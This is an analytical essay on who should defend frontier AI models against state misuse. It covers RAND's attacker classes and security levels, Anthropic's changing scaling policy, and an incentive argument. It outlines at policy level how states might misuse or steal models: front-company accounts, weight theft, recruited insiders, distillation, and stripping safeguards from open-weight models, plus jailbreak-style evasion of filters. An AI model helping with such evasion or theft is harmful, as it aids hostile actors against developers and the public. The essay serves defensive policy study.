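# Are Governments or AI Developers Responsible for Stopping Misuse of AI by States?

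## What is a state-level threat to an AI model, and what does it mean to be responsible for stopping it?

A state-level threat to an AI model is an attempt to misuse or steal it by a government, or by a group that a government directs and funds. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, design their defences mainly against individuals, criminals and small groups, and several have said that no company can hold off a national programme alone. Governments are the obvious candidates to stop these threats, since they have intelligence services, police and the power to make law, but a government can have all of these without accepting the duty to use them for this purpose. Most of the leading developers are American, so the question of who is responsible is largely about the United States, though the United Kingdom and the European Union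 differ from it in some respects.

### Weights, safeguards and frontier safety frameworks

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running those models cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. To run the model, the thief then needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the weights themselves may reveal.

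Safeguards are measures that prevent harmful use of a model or theft of its weights. Developers try to prevent harmful use by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious users and closing their accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such measures useful but imperfect, because users can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Most of these measures also depend on the developer running the model, since someone with the weights can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing.

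A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the severe risks its most capable models could pose and the safeguards those risks require. Companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Many consist of "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. All twelve cover misuse of deployed models and provide for their own revision, and eleven cover the security of model weights. At least one distinguished small actors from states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had one threshold for models that help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one for models that substantially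 help "moderately resourced state programs".

### Five routes open to a state

In a hypothetical case, a government sets up a unit of two hundred people to break into the software that runs other countries' power grids. The unit wants a leading American AI model to help it find flaws in that software.

The unit's easiest option is to sign up through a front company, pay by card and ask the model to review code. This is account misuse, meaning harmful use of a model through the developer's own product or programming interface. The developer can see the prompts and close the account, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies frequently disable accounts they find engaged in crime and screen some customers' identities. But the developer cannot easily tell who owns the front company, and a request to find a flaw in control software reads much the same whether it comes from an attacker or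 from the engineer who maintains the grid. An intelligence agency might know who owns the company but never see the prompts, so catching the unit would take information from both the agency and the developer.

If the developer gets lucky and closes the unit's accounts, the unit may try weight theft, which means breaking into the developer's network and copying the model's weights. With its own copy, it no longer needs an account. RAND lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software flaws to wiretaps and armed break-ins. The developer and its cloud provider hold the access logs and can block the transfer, and terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed than a password. These defences may not be enough against a state. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state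 attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence agency may therefore recognise a method that the developer's security team has never seen, and could warn the developer or disrupt the attackers abroad. Once the weights are on the unit's own machines, the developer can't see or refuse the unit's requests to the model.

The unit could also bribe or threaten an engineer, or get one of its own officers hired. An insider who takes the weights commits weight theft just as a hacker would, but different people could notice it: colleagues, the personnel department, and a counter-intelligence service that knows the unit's recruiters. The developer can reduce the danger by giving fewer people access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

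Insiders can also take the know-how behind a model, some of which a researcher can give away in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework from weights to this know-how. Experts in the paper's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting people and sounding them out, as the top threat. A state that steals the know-how can build a comparable model sooner. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

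A state can also copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights, through distillation. It uses many accounts to send the model a great number of questions, then trains its own model on the answers. The developer can see this traffic and cut it off, as can any cloud company that resells access. RAND's recommended defences include a cap on the number of queries from one set of credentials, which an attacker could try to evade by using more credentials. Each question may be harmless, so a filter for dangerous content may find nothing, and detection depends on someone spotting the pattern across accounts. A government would normally learn of the distillation only if the developer passed the evidence on. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed mainly that they were very uncertain how well distillation works as a way of stealing a frontier model.

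Finally, the unit may not need the American company. It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, remove the safeguards by further training and run it in its own building. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so the unit would give up some ability, but perhaps not much. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that people who run a model locally need not share any data with its developer, which makes misuse harder to monitor. The developer can stop this only before it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Hosting websites can take a model down, but that mostly hinders casual users.

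A government with enough money can also build its own model from scratch, in which case no foreign developer can stop it by closing an account or withholding a release. Only other governments can then act, by restricting the supply of advanced chips and monitoring the data centres that hold them, which are easy to see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which a country could import such chips only if it accepted international checks on its AI development. This might limit the programme's computing power, but it would not affect a model that the unit already has on its disks.

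### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How well a developer can protect a model from theft depends on who is trying to steal it. To make this protection comparable across companies, RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions. The staff and budget figures are upper limits for a single operation.

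| Class | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
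| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources such as legal cover | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
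| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions |

States appear in the top two classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, so SL4 and SL5 are the security levels that concern them. An OC5 operation can have ten times the staff of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the money. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A developer with a valuable model should therefore treat OC4 as an ordinary hazard, but it will face OC5 only if some government decides that this model is among the things it wants most. RAND says that SL1 through SL4 would "likely" stop the corresponding attackers, but only that one could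 plausibly claim this for SL5, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires the weights to sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they did not agree at all about the levels that matter for states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, and others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top of the scale is best read as informed judgement, with little public evidence to check it against.

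A state may not use its most advanced methods in an attack. Each class of attacker includes the abilities of the classes below it, and a government that can reach the weights with a stolen password has no reason to spend $10 million. Price is a poor guide in any case, since states reuse tools that they have already paid for. A high security level also does not protect against every kind of misuse by states, because RAND's scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It leaves out misuse through legitimate access, so a company at SL5 could still sell a subscription to a state's front company. It also does not apply to weights that a developer has published.

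### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who say that developers, or governments, are responsible for stopping such a unit may mean any of four things. The party may be able to stop it, with the knowledge, skill and means to do so. It may be obliged to, by a law, a contract or a promise. It may be authorised to, meaning that the law permits the necessary steps. Or it may be answerable if the defence fails, in which case others can demand an explanation, compensation or a resignation. A well-run fire service is responsible in all four senses, but with AI models a party may be responsible in some senses and not others.

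In the earlier example, the unit sends an officer to apply for a job at the developer. If the security service of the developer's country has a file connecting the applicant to the unit, the service can stop the plan. The developer can't, because it has only a CV and two references to go on. If the law lets the service show such a file to a private company only when a minister signs, the minister has the authority to share it. The obligation lies with the developer, which has promised in its framework to protect its weights from theft. If the applicant gets the job, the weights disappear and a power grid fails, the board will have to explain itself to investors and the minister to parliament, but the official who had the file may never be questioned in public.

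The details are invented, but a government really can find out more about a company's staff than the company can. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government personnel vetting among the ways the US government could help developers, along with intelligence-sharing and government penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. These measures would enable developers to do more, but none would by itself oblige a government to act or make it answerable for the result.

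### Three tests of a handoff

A handoff is the transfer of a defensive duty from developers to governments. A developer cannot complete one by announcing that it has reached its limit, because the government may not have agreed to anything. Three tests show whether the duty has moved:

1. A government has said that the duty is its own.
2. It has given a particular body the power and the money to carry the duty out.
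3. That body acts.

The statement has to commit whoever makes it to a task. A minister who calls foreign states' theft of model weights a grave danger has described a threat without accepting a task, and a strategy that urges companies to improve their security leaves the duty with them. Offers of help are harder to classify. An agency that advises any developer who asks has accepted a duty to advise, which is much less than a duty to stop the attack.

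Power and money are a separate test because governments often announce aims that no agency has the means to pursue. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the working ones had four things in common: a lead body with authority, resources and expertise; clear requirements; a way to check compliance; and a means of enforcing it. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less and security gaps were more frequent. Those regimes require companies to protect themselves, so they are only a partial guide to cases where a government does the defending, but the government still needs authority, resources and expertise.

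Action is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. A regulator leaves a public record of inspections, orders and fines. An intelligence agency that warns a developer about a planted applicant will probably tell nobody else, so silence from an agency is weaker evidence of inaction than silence from a regulator. But an agency's silence is not evidence of action either, and the public can hardly hold a government accountable for a duty it performs only in secret.

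A government may also meet its responsibility on one route and fail on another. Hunting foreign hackers who are trying to steal a model's weights does not stop a front company from using the model through a paid account, so we have to ask who is responsible for each of the five routes separately.

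## What have developers said about defending against states?

In their public policies, AI developers have declared most state attackers out of scope, written rules that don't mention states, made strong protection depend on rivals providing it too, and said that they need help from governments. A company can hold any of these four positions without claiming that defending against states is the government's duty and not its own. Anthropic has held all four at some point, but it never made that claim from version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025 to version 3.4 in July 2026.

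Anthropic's choices matter beyond the company because it published the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

### The attackers Anthropic left out in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not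 established that it had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list leaves out state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with a new method of attack or through an insider. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit unpatched software flaws. Anthropic therefore meant to withstand a foreign intelligence service that sent the same malicious email to a thousand companies, but did not promise to withstand one that spent a year building a tool to get into Anthropic's own network.

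Anthropic excluded these attackers because it judged that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, and it expected further testing to confirm this. That reasoning leaves open who should stop a state from misusing AI. The claim is plausible for the weapons ASL-3 was meant to address, since a government with a biological weapons programme already employs people who know more than an undergraduate and would gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners.

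However, a thief gets all of the model's capabilities. The unit in the earlier example wants to attack power grids, and a model that can't help a weapons biologist may still be very good at finding flaws in software. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyber attacks, which Anthropic listed as a capability that needed ongoing assessment and might later require stronger safeguards. The argument that a state would gain little therefore applied to weapons of mass destruction but not to hacking.

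Version 2.2 also widened the exclusion of insiders, in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider whom a state had compromised and every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights or the right to request temporary access. Only employees with neither kind of access remained in scope.

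Anthropic gave two reasons for this change, which the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats. The first was that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The second was that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the overall risk. Both reasons make sense if the worry is large numbers of amateurs. But a state needs to recruit only one employee who can steal the weights, so it doesn't matter how many others could.

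Although states were out of scope, the weights still had some protection against them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than a hundred new security controls, several of which would hinder any thief. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a low enough limit would make copying them slow and easy to notice, even if the attacker were already deep inside the network. Another control requires employees who need access to give a reason and get a second person's approval, so one bribed engineer could not act alone. Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks, as RAND requires at SL5. Because it had excluded states, Anthropic did not claim these measures would be enough against a state that was after its weights.

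The deployment standard had a similar limit. In version 2.2, Anthropic described both ASL-3 standards as protection against non-state adversaries. The filters it added to Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, so a front company asking for a review of control software would not have triggered them. Anthropic could also exempt customers from some filters after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. A well-run front company might pass all three checks, since none uses the intelligence needed to identify its owner.

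Anthropic had already narrowed its promises on distillation in October 2024, when it removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, saying these models were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but the ASL-3 security standard it activated seven months later was about the theft of model weights.

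### A promise to defend against states later

Anthropic planned to address states eventually. In March 2025, it added a threshold to version 2.1 of its policy for models that substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In biology, a model would meet this threshold if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 protections, which it promised to describe in a later update.

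Anthropic set a second threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. These would require at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic said would protect against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries, though it said it might need even stronger security.

These clauses nearly contradict the claim that defending against states is the government's job. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which for its most capable future models included preventing states from obtaining the weights. It also said it believed the policy's safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Anthropic had therefore accepted an obligation, although nobody outside the company could enforce it.

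Under an exception to this promise, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government entity whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but this did not oblige the government to act.

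### What Anthropic hoped governments would do

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that when it wrote the first version in 2023, it recognised that the countermeasures for the most capable models, such as making them robust against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that by the time such models arrived, the world would clearly see the danger and Anthropic could work with governments on the safeguards it could not provide alone.

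This had not happened. Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly", that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to make meaningful progress at the US federal level. It still thought effective government involvement was necessary and achievable, but now described it as a long-term project that would not happen just because models became more capable.

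Anthropic attributed this only partly to governments. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be weak. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In early 2026, Anthropic was therefore asking governments to act but could not give them proof of the danger.

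Anthropic counted it as a success that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. These laws adopted the part of Anthropic's approach that companies could already carry out. Anthropic also wanted governments to help with state-level threats, but its announcement mentions no government that had offered to.

To show how hard the problem was, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". This supports the claim that a developer needs a government's help to protect its weights from a state's top-priority operations. RAND's scale does not cover a state that uses the model through a paid account, so the quote does not support the claim for that kind of misuse. The only support for it in the announcement is Anthropic's own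 judgement that no company could manage alone.

The announcement also fits poorly with the earlier policy. In May 2025 Anthropic had called its safeguards achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later it said the stronger measures in that policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail, so it may not have known how demanding the standard would be until it tried to prepare for it. Either way, a government that relied on the 2025 text would have had good reason to think Anthropic intended to handle state-level theft itself.

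### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

From version 3.0 on, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused development to build strong protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the world might be less safe.

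Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the latest version found, took effect on July 8, 2026. The table below compares the policy's two sets of measures for the three thresholds that relate to misuse and theft.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
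| Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers; security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Fund ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development; search for jailbreaks; publish risk reports with outside review | Make the same argument for all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and for insiders with full access; security roughly in line with SL4 |

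Anthropic's recommendations mention users backed by top-tier states only for the most capable models. For the first threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For the last, it expects to lead the industry but says that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its plan at that point includes research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April 2026 that it had launched the first of these projects. This research may eventually produce a defence against states, but so far Anthropic has promised only to look for one.

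The recommendation also covers malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic had excluded these people in 2025. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to use AI to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders. That might catch a foreign officer on the staff, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommended standard.

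Even the recommendation may fall short of its aim, because a model that could replace a top research team would surely be among the things a government wanted most, and RAND designed SL5, not SL4, to defend against operations of that priority. Anthropic would set the level of security by the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. A weaker defence could then be enough if enough countries joined, but only governments could bring the most dangerous attackers into the regime.

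Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model at the third threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Neither commitment to delay applies when several companies are close together and one has weak security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to.

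The thresholds also no longer mention states. The 2025 policy referred to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced them with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and since May 2026 the policy has referred to a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Either a state programme or a rich private group could fit this description. The new wording is easier to test, since an evaluator can measure a team's skills without knowing who pays it, but readers can no longer tell from it whether Anthropic has governments in mind.

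Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and the earlier reference to cyber operations, without explanation. They suggest Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. None of the thresholds in version 3.4 is about cyber attacks, so the framework doesn't cover a unit that wants to break into power grids, whoever employs it. Anthropic says its usage policy deals with harms that the framework leaves out.

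Anthropic thinks the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough. If countries do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards. The developers would still do the defending, and the government would make sure that all of them do it. Anthropic's use of RAND adds a second role for governments, in which security agencies help developers protect their weights but don't take over the defence.

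### The criticism of version 3.0

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lowered the starting point for future protections. Anthropic previously started from a high level and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. They note that Anthropic did not reduce any protection already in place. It did weaken its commitment to future security, since SL4 is now only a recommendation.

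Williams and Freund are most critical of what Anthropic has done since. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, then regulation is the solution, and Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong rules. They acknowledge that it has taken some steps and that the political climate is difficult, but they think it has done less than its own argument calls for. It is fair to ask any developer that says it needs the government what it has done to get the government to act.

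They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as setting a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

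Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, explained the company's reasoning in a long post. Williams and Freund report that he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, said that standards such as SL5 are not currently possible, and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argued that the old policy created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

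Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. My one reservation is that the security standard claimed to be impossible is SL5, while the one Anthropic turned into a recommendation is roughly SL4. SL4 may also be too expensive for a company whose rivals do without it, but that is a problem of cost and competition. A government could address it by requiring SL4 of every company, without defending the servers itself.

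### Other developers

Other leading developers have taken some of the same positions. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set one threshold for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats and a higher one for models that help experts develop new ones. A state's scientists would come under the higher threshold because of their skill, not because they work for a government.

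In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended its security levels to the whole industry. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections, a condition Anthropic made prominent a year later. Meta considered state actors in its own 2025 framework, but it had also published the weights of its Llama models, which any government could download.

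## Does it follow that the duty belongs to governments?

A developer may say that it cannot hold off a state alone, but it takes a further argument to conclude that governments have the duty to stop misuse. There is a good argument for this, but it supports only duties to help, pay or compel developers, and to do a few tasks that nobody else could do. Developers remain responsible for most of the daily defence, above all against misuse through paid accounts.

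### The argument and who makes it

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Stopping a determined state takes intelligence, counter-intelligence, thorough vetting of staff, secure sites and a credible threat of retaliation. Governments have these, and companies cannot build them for themselves.
2. A company bears only part of the loss when a state steals or misuses its model, so it spends less on defence than the public interest requires.
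3. National defence, foreign relations and the control of classified knowledge about weapons are functions of the state, and a company has no authority to perform them.
4. A company that pays for strong defences while its rivals do not will fall behind them.
5. When the public badly needs a defence, the duty to provide it belongs to whoever has the means, the motive and the authority.
6. Therefore, the duty to defend AI models against states belongs to governments.

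The first four premises describe the capability, incentives, authority and collective action of companies and governments. The conclusion is about what governments have a duty to do, so it doesn't follow without the fifth premise.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue for the first three premises in *AI Security Priorities*. Their security agenda for the whole field draws on interviews and a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society. The workshop ranked the priorities but did not vote on the premises, which are the views of the individual experts who wrote the analysis of each priority. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular may benefit if people follow the paper's advice.

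Their most concrete argument for the capability premise is about vetting. An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and social media, and false statements to the investigators can have legal consequences. North Korean operatives have already obtained IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A criminal records check does little to catch them, because it searches the record of the person whose identity was stolen.

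Gekker and colleagues point out that private labs lack the authority to conduct foreign relations, and that only a government can designate and run sites with classified protections. Classified knowledge also matters for testing models, because a developer whose staff have no clearance may be unable to tell whether its model's answer about a nuclear warhead is correct.

An essay published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues for collective action because a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders don't follow. Anthropic similarly holds that the strongest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. The essay also illustrates the incentive problem with the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime.

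None of these writers concludes that governments should take over the defence. Gekker and colleagues want a national strategy that sets out what companies must do and how the government will help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes no policy recommendations, so it assigns the duty to nobody. It does report that most risk management is still voluntary. This gives some practical support to the second and fourth premises, because a company can drop a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive.

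### What RAND found about SL5

The capability premise depends heavily on RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that implementing all of SL5's measures would probably require help from the national security community. RAND based its security levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies.

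RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the SL5 measures still had to be developed. For example, SL5 requires isolation, which is hard to maintain when a commercial model has to answer requests from outside. RAND recommended developing a tamper-resistant device that would use a model's weights without revealing them, much as a hardware security module does with a secret key.

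Later work is consistent with this judgement and adds estimates of how long each security level would take to reach. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from the national security community, whereas RAND had said only that such support would likely be needed. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that SL5 would take five years of research and development. According to IFP, no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

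These estimates are not independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the 2024 report and the 2026 agenda, and the IFP essay comes from the team that devised the security levels. These researchers know the subject well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

The dates also weaken the capability premise in one respect. Gekker and colleagues think private money could pay for SL4, the level meant to stop most ordinary state operations. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, but a company can hire people who have it. If this is right, companies are unable to protect themselves only against the handful of operations that a leading state gives top priority. For the far more common state attacks, the obstacles are cost and competition, which the second and fourth premises cover.

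Know-how may be harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, as RAND noted when it extended its scale beyond weights. Counter-intelligence therefore matters more for know-how, and companies have the least capacity for it.

### Needing help is not the same as handing over the duty

A government that vets all applicants takes on one part of the defence. If it warns the developer about the foreign officer in the earlier example, the developer still has to reject the officer's application. The developer also has to limit what other employees can access, patch its servers and notice if someone starts copying files.

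The SL5 measures divide in much the same way. RAND calls for supervised access to the weights, regular device inspections, strict limits on moving data and a policy of putting security before availability. These all concern how a developer runs its own buildings, staff and machines. An agency can advise on them or test them, but only the people running the site can carry them out every day. RAND recommended measures only for AI organisations and left the roles of other parties to future work, so its remark about needing help was not a proposal to transfer the duty.

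Others who expect governments to be involved also describe their role as helping developers. Belfield thinks companies may have to seek advice and support from their state's intelligence agencies at the top of SL4 and at SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project whose more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs and national security leaders, are writing a technical roadmap and standard for SL5. A standard sets requirements for whoever runs a facility, which today is the developer.

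IFP's proposal for highly secure data centres comes closest to transferring the duty to government. The government would own the centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, on the model of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. A government that owned and guarded them would have accepted a large part of the duty to prevent theft. But IFP recommends developing such tools to give the country the option of using them, and it leaves open whether their use would be compulsory, subsidised or voluntary.

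The authority premise also allows for a good deal of private defence, because national defence can be a function of the state even when a private company provides some of the security. Defence contractors, for example, handle classified work on their own premises, under government clearances for both the site and the staff. Gekker and colleagues suggest adapting these clearances for AI developers.

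Deterrence is different because a developer cannot impose sanctions on the country that robbed it, expel diplomats or threaten to retaliate. If anyone has a duty to deter the theft of model weights, it must be a government. Gekker and colleagues say that the US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, though proving it in public is harder. They also say that no US office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. So the argument succeeds in principle for deterrence, but a government may not act even when no one else can.

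### What the incentive premise supports

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive premise works. A developer can buy a defence for $2 billion a year that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. A theft would cost the developer $8 billion and society as a whole $100 billion, including the developer's loss. The defence lowers the chance of theft by 15 percentage points, so each year it saves the developer an expected

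0.15 × $8 billion = $1.2 billion.

This is less than the price, and a developer that thinks only of its own accounts will decline. For society the saving is

0.15 × $100 billion = $15 billion,

or seven and a half times the price. Better technology would not change the developer's mind. Even a perfect defence at the same price would save it only 0.20 × $8 billion = $1.6 billion.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to change the outcome, and a government is the obvious candidate. But it can do so in several ways, which the table compares with having no defence, in billions of dollars a year.

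| Arrangement | Developer | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires the developer to buy the defence | −0.8 | +13.8 | +13 |
| The government pays the developer a subsidy of $1 billion | +0.2 | +12.8 | +13 |
| The government provides the same defence at the same cost | +1.2 | +11.8 | +13 |

Society gains $13 billion under each arrangement, and only who pays differs. The government could also make the developer liable for more of the harm. If a theft would cost the developer more than about $13.3 billion, the developer would buy the defence out of self-interest.

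A government takeover is the best choice only if the government would defend better or more cheaply than the developer. If the government spent $3 billion a year and brought the chance of theft down to 2%, society would gain $15 billion after costs, and a takeover would be worthwhile. If it spent $3 billion to reach the same 5%, society would gain $12 billion and would have done better to compel the developer. The incentive premise is not enough to determine which of them is better at the job.

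The calculation also depends on the defence working, and some of RAND's experts doubted that it would work against top-priority state operations. If spending $2 billion only reduced the chance of theft from 20% to 19%, society would save $1 billion in expected losses, and the defence would not be worth buying for anybody.

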